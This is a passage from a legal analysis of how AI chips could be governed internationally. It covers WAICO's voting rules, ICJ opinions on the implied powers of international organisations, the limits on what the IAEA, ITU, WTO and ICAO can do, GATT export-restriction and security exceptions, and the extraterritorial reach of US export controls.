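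With 29 members, the quorum would be 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes would be enough, not 13 as Magliveras calculates. The figures below assume that everyone present votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With 38 members, fewer than half could therefore adopt a decision. Magliveras also worries that one vote would be enough if only three states had joined and two attended, but both would have to agree unless one abstained and the Council followed the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes.

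The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Xinhua reported that the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026, and Yicai reported that China's Foreign Ministry described China as the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti. No other country appears to have ratified or accepted it so far. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's own decree took effect that day, and the site may have confused the two.

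A third ratification would create WAICO with three members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls the original signatories founding members, but a signatory that has not ratified would have no vote. Members will pay annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. China will probably provide most of the money until many more states ratify, and poorer members may hesitate to outvote the country that funds and hosts the organisation.

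## How far the founding treaties of existing organisations stretch

Negotiating a new organisation takes years, so governments that want to act quickly might ask an existing one to regulate AI chips. The founding treaties of the most likely candidates do not mention chips, but an organisation may have implied powers beyond those its treaty states. The International Court of Justice has explained these powers mainly in advisory opinions, which lawyers rely on heavily although they do not bind states.

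### Three opinions on implied powers

In September 1948 members of a Zionist armed group killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter did not say whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such a death, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice. *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) held that the UN could claim both for its own losses and for those of the victim or the victim's family.

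The judges reasoned that the UN sends people on dangerous missions, and that these people cannot act independently if they have to rely on their own governments for protection. The UN also could not function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a claim. The judges concluded that the UN had powers that arose "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". All fifteen agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four dissented on whether it could claim for the victim. One of them, Green Hackworth of the United States, argued that implied powers must flow from powers the treaty expressly grants.

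Under this reasoning, an organisation that already had inspectors in data centres could claim compensation if a host country's guards injured one of them. But the reasoning would not entitle any existing organisation to send inspectors in, because none has a duty that makes inspecting AI chips essential.

The opinion also matters for countries that do not join a new organisation. Israel was not yet a UN member, and the court held that fifty states, then the vast majority of the international community, could create an organisation whose legal personality did not depend on recognition by each non-member. A compute agency with similarly wide membership could presumably bring a claim against a non-member, though that state would still have no duty to obey the agency's chip limits. An organisation with three members, as China's WAICO may have at first, could hardly rely on the same argument.

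The next case arose because several members refused to pay for UN troops, who by 1961 were in the Middle East and the Congo. Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly divides "the expenses of the Organization" among the members. The objectors argued that peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility, and that the Council had to arrange the funding through special agreements with members. The International Court of Justice rejected this by nine votes to five in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962).

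The International Court of Justice held that UN action is presumed to be within the organisation's powers if it can fairly be called appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. The UN has no procedure for testing whether its actions are valid, so each organ must initially judge its own jurisdiction. But the court added that the UN's purposes are broad, not unlimited, and that members keep their freedom of action except where they have given it up. Only the Security Council can order coercive measures.

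For chips, the 1962 opinion mostly helps the General Assembly. The Assembly could set up a body to study computing power, keep a voluntary register of large data centres or send observers to countries that invited them, and anyone who challenged these actions would have to overcome the presumption that they were lawful. The Assembly could also charge the cost to all 193 members, including the United States. It could not order South Korea to cap memory-chip production, or send observers to a Korean factory uninvited.

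In 1993, the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would breach states' legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. Specialised agencies such as the WHO, which are autonomous organisations linked to the UN and each responsible for one field, may request an opinion only on legal questions within the scope of their activities. The court refused to answer by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996).

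The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) distinguishes the effects of nuclear weapons from their legality. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the judges accepted that these let it prepare for the medical consequences of a nuclear attack. But patients would need the same treatment whether or not the attack was lawful, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its job. The WHO had argued that prevention was the only real remedy, and the court replied that the WHO could take only the preventive steps within its listed functions.

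The judges also considered how states had divided work between organisations. Unlike a state, an international organisation has no general competence. The UN deals with the use of force and the regulation of armaments, and specialised agencies may not take over those subjects merely because weapons affect their work. The court gave the General Assembly an opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons on the same day, so the WHO's mistake was asking about a matter that belonged to another body.

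By the same logic, the WHO could study whether AI models help people make pathogens and advise hospitals on how to prepare, but it could not license the chips used to train those models. The opinion also creates a problem for anyone who justifies strict controls by comparing AI chips to weapons, because the more convincing the comparison is, the harder it becomes to give a specialised agency the job of regulating the chips.

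### A test for new tasks

The court has never combined these opinions into one formula, but they suggest four questions to ask when an organisation wants to do something its founding treaty does not mention:

1. Does the action serve a purpose stated in the treaty?
2. Does the organisation need this power to do a job the treaty already gives it?
3. Is the subject within its field, or have states given it to another body?
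4. Have the members accepted similar action in the past?

Stated purposes count for more in the UN's case because they are so wide. For a body with a narrow field, the subject matter will usually decide whether it has the power to act. Past practice helps to show what the members understood the treaty to mean, but a majority cannot use it to rewrite the treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that following the correct voting procedure does not give an organisation a power it lacks.

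An organisation that passes the test is allowed to act, but its members may still have no duty to obey it or to let its staff in.

### Four organisations that might take on chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can all bind their members in some way, but none can ban making or running an AI chip because of its computing power.

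| Organisation | Purpose | Can it bind members? | Collect data on chips | Set standards for chips | Inspect chips | Forbid chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Peaceful use of atomic energy | Yes, mainly through safeguards agreements they accept | Only for its nuclear work | No | Only incidentally, at nuclear sites | No |
| ITU | Cooperation on telecommunications | Yes, through regulations they consent to | Yes, where telecommunications are involved | Yes, but only voluntary ones on telecommunications | No | No |
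| WTO | Rules and a forum for trade | Yes, through trade agreements and dispute rulings | Yes, on trade and trade restrictions | No | No | No |
| ICAO | Safe and orderly civil aviation | Yes, but they can depart from most standards | Only for aviation | Only for aviation equipment | Only as part of aviation audits | Only for aviation safety or security |

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA is to enlarge "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". It may inspect nuclear projects that it assists, and other nuclear activities if the state concerned asks. At those sites, its inspectors have access to "all places and data" needed to account for nuclear material, which could include records on a server. Even if a reactor under IAEA safeguards powered a data centre, the inspectors' job would be to check the uranium, not the computers.

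The IAEA's Statute probably doesn't allow the agency to verify a chip agreement between the United States and China, even if both ask it to. The argument that it does rests on a passage that lets the agency apply safeguards, at the parties' request, to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". The words "in the field of atomic energy" arguably limit only a different part of the sentence, about requests by a single state. But a treaty's terms have to be read in light of its purpose, and the article on safeguards deals with reactors, fissionable materials and the projects that use them. The argument would be much stronger if every member agreed with it, because no state would then be using the Statute to object.

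The other passage defines "source material". After listing uranium and thorium, it adds "such other material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine". The definition concerns the raw materials of nuclear fuel, so the board could not use it to cover silicon wafers, even though a literal reading would let a majority of the 35-member board do so. Listing a material also would not give inspectors access to every factory that used it, because safeguards would still require a project or a request.

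Members could amend the Statute openly instead. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members, or roughly 120 of about 180. It then binds every member, though one that objects may leave. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, and 25 years later it still had too few acceptances to take effect.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN specialised agency, exists to promote the "improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". Its constitution defines telecommunication to include signals "of any nature" sent by wire, radio or optical systems. The chips in a large cluster constantly exchange signals over cables, so one could argue that the ITU already has authority over part of AI training.

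That argument might support a technical standard for connections between chips, but not a limit on training. States' duties under the ITU constitution concern stations that provide international services or can cause harmful radio interference, and a network inside a data centre normally does neither. Renting computing power to a customer abroad does use international telecommunications, but the ITU's authority over the connection does not extend to the calculations the customer runs. A data centre in orbit would need radio frequencies, which governments register with the ITU, but registration is meant to prevent interference, regardless of what the satellite computes.

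The ITU has two sets of regulations that bind its members, one on radio and one on international telecommunications. A revision normally binds only states that consent to it. A state that signs a revision and then stays silent for 36 months counts as having consented, but this rule does not apply to states that refuse to sign. In 2012, 89 states signed a revision of the telecommunications regulations, while the United States and 54 others did not, partly because they feared it would give the ITU a role in governing the internet. Rules on AI chips would probably meet at least as much resistance.

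The ITU has found voluntary standards easier. In March 2025 it adopted one for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). It has since set up groups on robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. Governments can write such standards into national law, which is how ITU recommendations often gain legal force in practice (Jianyun Huang, Völkerrechtsblog). But the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thinks binding global rules on AI are essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

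The 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) makes it the "common institutional framework for the conduct of trade relations" among its members. Chips are traded goods, so the WTO has a better claim to deal with them than the other three bodies. It already asks members to report their export restrictions every two years, and it could publish a comparison of the controls on AI chips. Its dispute panels can also rule on whether one member's restrictions break its promises to another.

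The WTO exists mainly to limit trade barriers, and no rule lets it order a factory to make fewer chips or a government to stop exporting them. Its dispute panels may not add to members' obligations. Three-quarters of the members can adopt an official interpretation of the agreements, but the founding treaty bars them from using this power to get around the amendment procedure. Members could negotiate a new agreement on trade in chips within the WTO, but they would have to consent to it.

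**ICAO.** The 1944 Chicago Convention gives ICAO the job of developing international air navigation and air transport. It can adopt standards on a list of aviation subjects and on other matters concerning the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". That phrase leaves room for new technology, so ICAO could set standards for AI chips in cockpits or air traffic control. It can also restrict lithium batteries in servers shipped by air because of the fire risk, but it could not ban a server on the grounds that someone might use it to train a dangerous model.

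Even within aviation, states may depart from an ICAO standard, but they must notify ICAO of the difference. Huang credits this openness with creating a habit of compliance. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection with expert chapters on ICAO and other institutions, concludes that governments should ask which functions AI needs instead of looking for the single best institution to copy. That is sensible advice for designing a new body, but it does not help ICAO take on chips itself. States agreed to ICAO's audits and standards for aircraft, and the success of those methods in aviation does not mean that states have consented to their use for chips.

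### Growth through practice

This account may seem too strict, because organisations do outgrow their founding treaties. The UN Charter, for example, does not mention peacekeeping, yet the UN had nearly 20,000 soldiers in the Congo at the height of its peacekeeping operation there.

The UN created its first armed peacekeeping force during the Suez crisis of 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt and British and French vetoes blocked the Security Council. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a plan on 4 November, set up a command the next day and approved the force's functions on 7 November, all without a dissenting vote. It then charged members for the force year after year. In 1960 the Security Council authorised the Secretary-General to give the Congo military help, and he chose which countries would send troops. Critics objected that the Charter left that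 choice to the Council, but the International Court of Justice answered that the Council had repeatedly endorsed his actions.

The same thing could happen with AI, and nothing in the court's opinions rules it out. An agency that tests models today might start listing data centres, then visit them by invitation, and after ten years its members might regard both as part of its job.

But peacekeeping is a limited precedent for regulating chips. It served the UN's first stated purpose, maintaining international peace, while no existing organisation has the purpose of controlling computing power. The force in Egypt also depended on Egypt's consent. The Secretary-General advised in 1956 that the Assembly could not station it in a country that had not agreed, and the UN withdrew it when Egypt asked it to leave in May 1967. A country that had been admitting chip inspectors could likewise send them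 home unless a treaty obliged it to admit them.

Practice is also weak evidence of consent when important members object. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Percy Spender* agreed with the court's result in 1962 but rejected the idea that a majority could in effect amend the Charter by repeatedly exceeding its powers. The Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay for peacekeeping even after the court's opinion. Under the Charter, members two years behind with their contributions can lose their vote in the Assembly, and the Assembly held almost no formal votes in its 1964 session so that it would not have to apply this rule to the Soviet Union.

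In the WHO case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat one contested resolution, or scattered remarks in older ones, as evidence of an agreed practice. As long as the United States objects to global governance of AI, other governments will find it hard to argue that the members as a whole have accepted international control of chips.

### The UN's new bodies on AI

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, both with deliberately narrow mandates. General Assembly Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

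The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, consult outside experts, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

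The panel could therefore summarise research on who owns the world's AI chips, or compare ways of detecting large training runs. The resolution gives it no right to demand sales figures from Nvidia or power records from a data centre. If the panel told governments to cap chip production, its report would probably not count as non-prescriptive.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups, lasting up to two days. Participants discuss cooperation and share experience on subjects including safety, human rights, human oversight and the compatibility of national rules. Computing power comes up only as something developing countries need more of, in a passage about building their capacity in high-performance computing. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also try to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities,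 which will feed into later UN discussions.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Days earlier, the panel had warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they needed until it was too late to act, as Stokel-Walker reports. Neither body can do much about this by itself, because both must rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions, and the resolution limits both to the non-military domain. That limit would be a particular problem for any work on chips, since an army can use the same processors as a software company, and a count that left out military clusters would not reassure a rival government.

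The General Assembly could widen these mandates with another resolution. It may decide whether to continue them during the session that begins in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for both bodies. Under the court's 1962 reasoning, it could lawfully add a voluntary register of data centres at the same time.

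## Whether trade law allows chip supply to be cut off

Countries that cannot buy AI chips have no general right to them, but a promise that WTO members made to each other in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) may help. The GATT dates from 1947, is now part of the WTO's rules, and binds every important government in the chip supply chain, including Taiwan's.

### The rule against export restrictions

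Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids members to restrict exports to one another except through "duties, taxes or other charges". The ban expressly covers quotas and export licences. If the United States refuses a licence for Nvidia chips bound for Malaysia, it breaches this rule unless an exception applies. Taxing the shipment would not breach it, but the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I:1, a member that gives an advantage to goods destined for one country must give it to like goods destined for every other member. If Japanese buyers can import a chip without an American licence, Malaysian buyers should be able to as well.

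Governments cannot avoid Article XI by acting informally. Under a 1986 arrangement with the United States, Japan monitored its companies' export prices for memory chips and pressed them not to sell below cost. The European Economic Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel held that Japan was restricting exports even though its guidance was not legally binding. Members of a coalition such as Pax Silica could therefore break the rule by informally discouraging sales.

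The GATT covers only goods, while a separate WTO agreement covers services, including renting out computing power. The American rule of November 2026 probably falls partly under both agreements, because it withholds chips based on what a data centre rents to its customers.

### Shortages and conservation

Under Article XI:2(a), a member may temporarily restrict exports to prevent or relieve a critical shortage of food or another product essential to it. China relied on this exception when the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged its export duties and quotas on nine raw materials, including magnesium, zinc and bauxite. The quota on a type of bauxite used to line furnaces had been in place for about a decade. China argued that its reserves of this bauxite might last only 16 more years.

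In January 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against China on the exception for temporary measures against critical shortages. It held that a temporary measure must meet a passing need, and that a shortage is critical only if it is of decisive importance. By that standard, Taiwan could probably restrict chip exports for a few months after an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, but it could not use the exception for a permanent ban meant to slow AI development abroad.

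China lost again in 2014 over its export limits on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. It defended its quotas under Article XX(g), which allows measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The panel found that the quotas served China's industrial policy by keeping materials available to its own manufacturers. The Appellate Body upheld the ruling, and China dropped the quotas within months.

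The conservation exception is more useful to exporters of gallium than to exporters of chips, because chips are not a natural resource. Article XX(j) looks more promising for chips because it covers measures essential to distributing products in short supply. But governments that use it must respect the principle that all members are entitled to "an equitable share of the international supply", which would rule out supplying allies and refusing everyone else. Countries seeking chips could cite this principle more usefully than the Declaration on the Right to Development, but the principle only limits the exception and does not entitle them to buy chips.

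### National security

Article XXI(b) allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security ...". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

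No panel ruled on this until April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail trade with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan by forcing traffic to detour through Belarus and banning some goods. Russia did not defend the restrictions in detail and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction over its security. The panel disagreed, in a report that *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces at length. The panel reasoned that the three situations would not limit governments if each could decide for itself whether they existed. The drafting history supported this view, since an American negotiator had warned in 1947 that an exception for any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

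The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found that the situation between Russia and Ukraine qualified because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions.

After that, Russia had little left to prove. A government may generally define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith and does not simply relabel trade interests as security interests. Its measures need only be a plausible way of protecting those interests, and it decides for itself whether they are necessary. Russia won, but the panel added that a government must explain itself more fully the further the emergency is from armed conflict.

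The United States did worse in December 2022, when a WTO panel ruled against the duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump had introduced in 2018 on national security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged the duties. In China's case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the duties exceeded the limits the United States had promised to keep, and that its exemptions for countries such as Australia and South Korea broke the most-favoured-nation rule. The United States pointed to a worldwide glut of steel, but the panel did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations. The other three panels reached the same conclusion on security, according to Third World Network.

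Later that month another WTO panel ruled on an American requirement to mark goods from Hong Kong as coming from "China". The United States had introduced it in 2020 in response to the crackdown on political freedoms in Hong Kong. The panel held that an emergency must amount to a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states. It accepted that many governments were deeply concerned about Hong Kong, but trade and cooperation had largely continued, and no country had cut diplomatic ties.

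That test does not suit AI very well, because the panel asked how badly relations between states had deteriorated, whatever the cause. A dangerous technology would not be an emergency by itself. A government that feared what a Brazilian laboratory might build would have to show that the danger had severely damaged relations between states. The 2019 panel's phrase "general instability" might cover the aftermath of an AI disaster, but probably not an attempt to prevent one.

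American lawyers would probably do better to rely on the exception for military supply. A chip sold to a Chinese weapons laboratory has an obvious link to the military, but the link is much weaker for one sold to an online shop. The 2019 panel indicated that a measure must have a close and genuine relationship to the trade in question. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out that WTO members have so far invoked only the emergency exception. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, warns that armies need so many kinds of goods that a broad reading could create a major loophole. The United States might welcome that loophole for cutting off chips, but China could also use it to cut off minerals.

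### Embargoes by the UN and by coalitions

Article XXI(c) protects any action a member takes to carry out its "obligations under the United Nations Charter" on peace and security. If the Security Council ordered every state to stop selling AI chips to a particular country, exporting states would have a complete defence and would not have to prove an emergency or a link to the military.

If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed on the same embargo among themselves, Article XXI(c) would not protect them, because the Charter does not oblige them to carry out each other's decisions. Each government would have to defend its own refusal to sell. The origin-marking panel also distinguished action that the Charter requires from action that a member chooses to take.

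Article XXI(c) probably would not cover a state that withholds chips because a resolution merely "calls upon" states to do so, since such a resolution creates no "obligations". Resolution 1540 does create obligations, but a government could rely on it only for controls that keep chips away from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

### China's complaint about American chip controls

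China brought a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after they began. The case, DS615, rests mainly on the rules against export restrictions and unequal treatment. China also alleges that the United States failed to publish and administer its controls properly, and it invokes WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

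A WTO dispute begins with consultations between the two governments. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations. The United States rejected Russia's request in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, Taipei Times (2023) reported. USTR lists the case as pending and records no later step. China could have requested a panel 60 days after it asked for consultations, and the United States could have delayed the panel by only one meeting, but China does not appear to have requested one.

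China would have a strong case under Article XI. The controls work through licences, and since January 2026 the licence conditions for some chips have capped shipments to China, which is very close to a quota. The United States would have difficulty proving that its relations with China have nearly broken down, because it sells China chips and has agreed a hotline with it. It could defend controls on sales to the Chinese army and its suppliers much more easily than controls on sales to all Chinese companies.

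China may have held back from pursuing its case because a victory could be used against its own controls on mineral exports. It has already accepted that panels may review security measures. In the Russian case, it argued that the panel had jurisdiction but should use it with extreme caution.

No WTO panel had applied the GATT to AI chip controls by June 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog, and no newer dispute over export limits on chips or critical minerals seems to have begun since China's complaint. Two older cases come close:

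- In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea asked for a panel the following year, as antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* reports, but withdrew its complaint in 2023 as relations improved.
- In November 2022 a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. It rejected Indonesia's argument that the ban relieved a critical shortage, and Indonesia appealed.

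China has brought other technology disputes to the WTO. In 2026 it requested a panel on India's tariffs on high-tech goods and incentives for solar energy, according to EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*. That case, however, concerns access to India's market.

### A treaty that bans sales to non-parties

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan conclude a treaty that forbids them to sell AI chips to non-parties, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would. Brazil does not join, and the United States refuses an export licence for chips bound for a data centre in São Paulo.

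The refusal breaches Article XI:1 of the GATT. It also breaches Article I:1, because American companies can still sell the same chips to Japan. It breaches Article XIII as well, which requires members to apply export restrictions to all destinations alike. The treaty is not in itself a defence, because its parties cannot waive the GATT rights of a country that has not joined it.

National security would probably not justify the refusal either, because the United States still has working relations with Brazil and the data centre does not supply an army. The parties might instead rely on Article XX(b), which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos under this exception. It also held that a government may act in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists, which would help the parties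 if experts still disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But Brazil could reply that a milder measure, such as selling the chips on condition that inspectors can monitor them, would reduce the danger just as well.

The opening words of Article XX also forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States lost a case on this point in 1998, after banning shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as it did. The Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected that the requirements were rigid and that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. In 2001 it accepted a more flexible version of the ban. Brazil could make a similar objection if it already supervised its data centres as strictly as the treaty required.

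The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, solves this problem with an exemption. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-parties, but the parties can exempt a non-party that meets the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it. No government ever challenged these measures in the GATT or the WTO, and every UN member has since joined the protocol, so no non-party is left to bring a challenge. A chip treaty with the same exemption would be easier to defend, though its members would have to sell to countries that obeyed the rules without joining.

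WTO members can also agree to waive the rules, as they did for the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds to keep rebel groups from using them to finance wars. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants, which raises the same problems under Articles I, XI and XIII as a chip ban would. The Security Council supported the scheme but did not order states to follow it, so Article XXI(c) offered no clear protection. In May 2003 the WTO's General Council waived the three articles for these restrictions, retroactive to January. The Council left open whether participants needed a waiver and said it was granting one for legal certainty. Members have since renewed it several times.

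To get a waiver for chips, the treaty's parties would have to describe the ban, state its purpose and explain why they could not achieve that purpose within WTO rules. Under the WTO's founding agreement, three-quarters of members, about 125 of 166, must approve it. The waiver must have an end date, and members must review it annually if it lasts more than a year. Even with a waiver, a country that lost trade because of the ban could bring a complaint about its loss.

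In practice, members try to decide by consensus, so Brazil could delay the waiver or perhaps block it. The diamond waiver was easier to obtain because most governments involved in the trade wanted the scheme. A waiver for a chip treaty would need votes from some of the countries the treaty was designed to exclude. The General Council has also struggled to agree on less divisive matters. A two-day meeting in October 2026 ended without concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

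### What a ruling is worth

If Brazil won its case, the panel would recommend that the United States bring its controls into line with the GATT. It would not order Nvidia to ship the chips or award Brazil damages for past losses. If the United States did not comply, the WTO could authorise Brazil to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, for example by raising tariffs on American goods.

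But a panel report has no binding force until the members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal. It lost its quorum on 11 December 2019 because the United States had been blocking new appointments, as the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* explains. The United States objects, among other things, that the body treated its own decisions as binding precedent. On 24 November 2026 it rejected, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies. The proposal had the support of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

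A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. The United States did this with the origin-marking report in January 2023. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) calls the appeal possibly self-contradictory, because the United States had itself disabled the Appellate Body. Washington had already announced that it would keep the marking requirement and would not "cede our judgment" on essential security to the WTO, according to Semafor's *The US can’t say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'*. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on clean-energy tax credits that China had won, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). China would have to expect another appeal if it won its case on chips.

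Dutch and Japanese controls are more exposed to a final ruling. The European Union, Japan and China take part in an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body. If China challenged the licensing of ASML's machines, the European Union could appeal to arbitrators but could not use an appeal to prevent a final ruling. The European Union and Japan could likewise get a final ruling on China's mineral controls. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* examines two awards by appeal arbitrators, on Colombian duties on frozen fries and Turkish measures on medicines. Neither involved anything as sensitive as chip controls, and a government that lost a security case might still refuse to comply.

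The European Union in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 also adopted laws that let them retaliate without the WTO's permission when an opponent blocks a dispute by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. Brazil could therefore raise tariffs on American goods after winning before a panel, though the United States could argue that those tariffs breached the GATT.

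## Whether one country's export law can bind chips and data centres abroad

A WTO panel would ask whether the United States may restrict trade in a chip. A Malaysian data-centre owner who needs an American licence to take on a Chinese customer can raise the more basic objection that the United States has no authority over a contract made in Malaysia.

### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926 a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish coal ship off Lesbos, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try a foreigner for something done outside Turkey. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

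The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) agreed with Turkey, by its president's casting vote. It held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. A state may therefore apply its laws to people, property and acts abroad unless international law prohibits it, as long as it does not enforce them on another state's territory. The court also reasoned that the officer's mistake had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory.

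Under the Lotus judgment alone, Malaysia would have to find a rule forbidding the American licence requirement. States later reversed the judgment's specific result by treaty, so only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may now prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Most lawyers now also expect a state that regulates conduct abroad to show a genuine connection with it, so the United States would have to justify its licence requirement. Dodge's *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* and Voetelink's *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) both apply this test to the foreign direct product rule but reach different conclusions.

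### Looking for a genuine connection

**Territory** is the least controversial connection. It covers a chip leaving California, but not one that TSMC sends from Taiwan to Malaysia.

**Nationality** lets the United States regulate Americans and American companies wherever they are. International law would therefore let it forbid Nvidia to sell its Taiwanese-made chips to anyone. The foreign direct product rule matters most when no American company is making the sale, for example when TSMC makes a chip for a Chinese designer or a Malaysian company resells a server. A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, as the International Court of Justice held in 1970. A subsidiary that an American cloud company incorporates in Malaysia is therefore Malaysian, although the United States can still give orders to its parent.

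A country can justify a law covering conduct abroad if that conduct has direct, substantial and foreseeable effects at home. American courts developed this effects doctrine for cases such as foreign price-fixing cartels. It fits chips badly, because renting a server in Malaysia harms the United States only if the customer trains a useful model, someone puts the model to military use, and that use threatens Americans.

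**Protection of the state** is the best argument for the American rules. Under this principle, a state may regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or other vital interests. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. Dodge does not think the principle covers the foreign direct product rule. Voetelink thinks it generally does, because the United States has consistently linked the rule to national security, and because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put civilian technology to military use. But Voetelink admits that building AI is very different from counterfeiting, and thinks the United States should explain more clearly how each rule protects the country.

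The remote-access rule of November 2026 is harder to defend on this ground. Its threshold exempts small customers, which helps, but above the threshold it covers an online bank in Shenzhen as well as a weapons laboratory. The bank could still rent the same chips in Virginia, or might get permission to buy H100s directly, so it is difficult to argue that the bank endangers the United States only when the chips it rents are in Malaysia.

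Part of the rule needs no such argument. Foreigners have no general right to American goods, so the United States can refuse to ship more chips to a data centre if it objects to the centre's customers. Fining a Malaysian owner for renting out chips already in Malaysia does need such an argument, because the fine punishes conduct in Malaysia.

For new sales, suppliers must warn buyers that a later change of use may require an American licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A buyer who accepts the chips after this warning has less reason to complain. Malaysia's position does not change, however, because a private company cannot give up its government's authority by contract.

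### Whether technology carries American law with it

The foreign direct product rule depends on the idea that American law applies to whatever people make with American technology. The case of the hard-disk maker Seagate shows how far this can extend. The company, which is incorporated in Ireland but has large operations in California, coated the surfaces of its disks in Singapore with machines made using controlled American technology. When Seagate sold the finished disks to Huawei, the American government treated the sales as export violations, and in 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. The disks were ordinary commercial goods that Seagate could sell to most customers without a licence.

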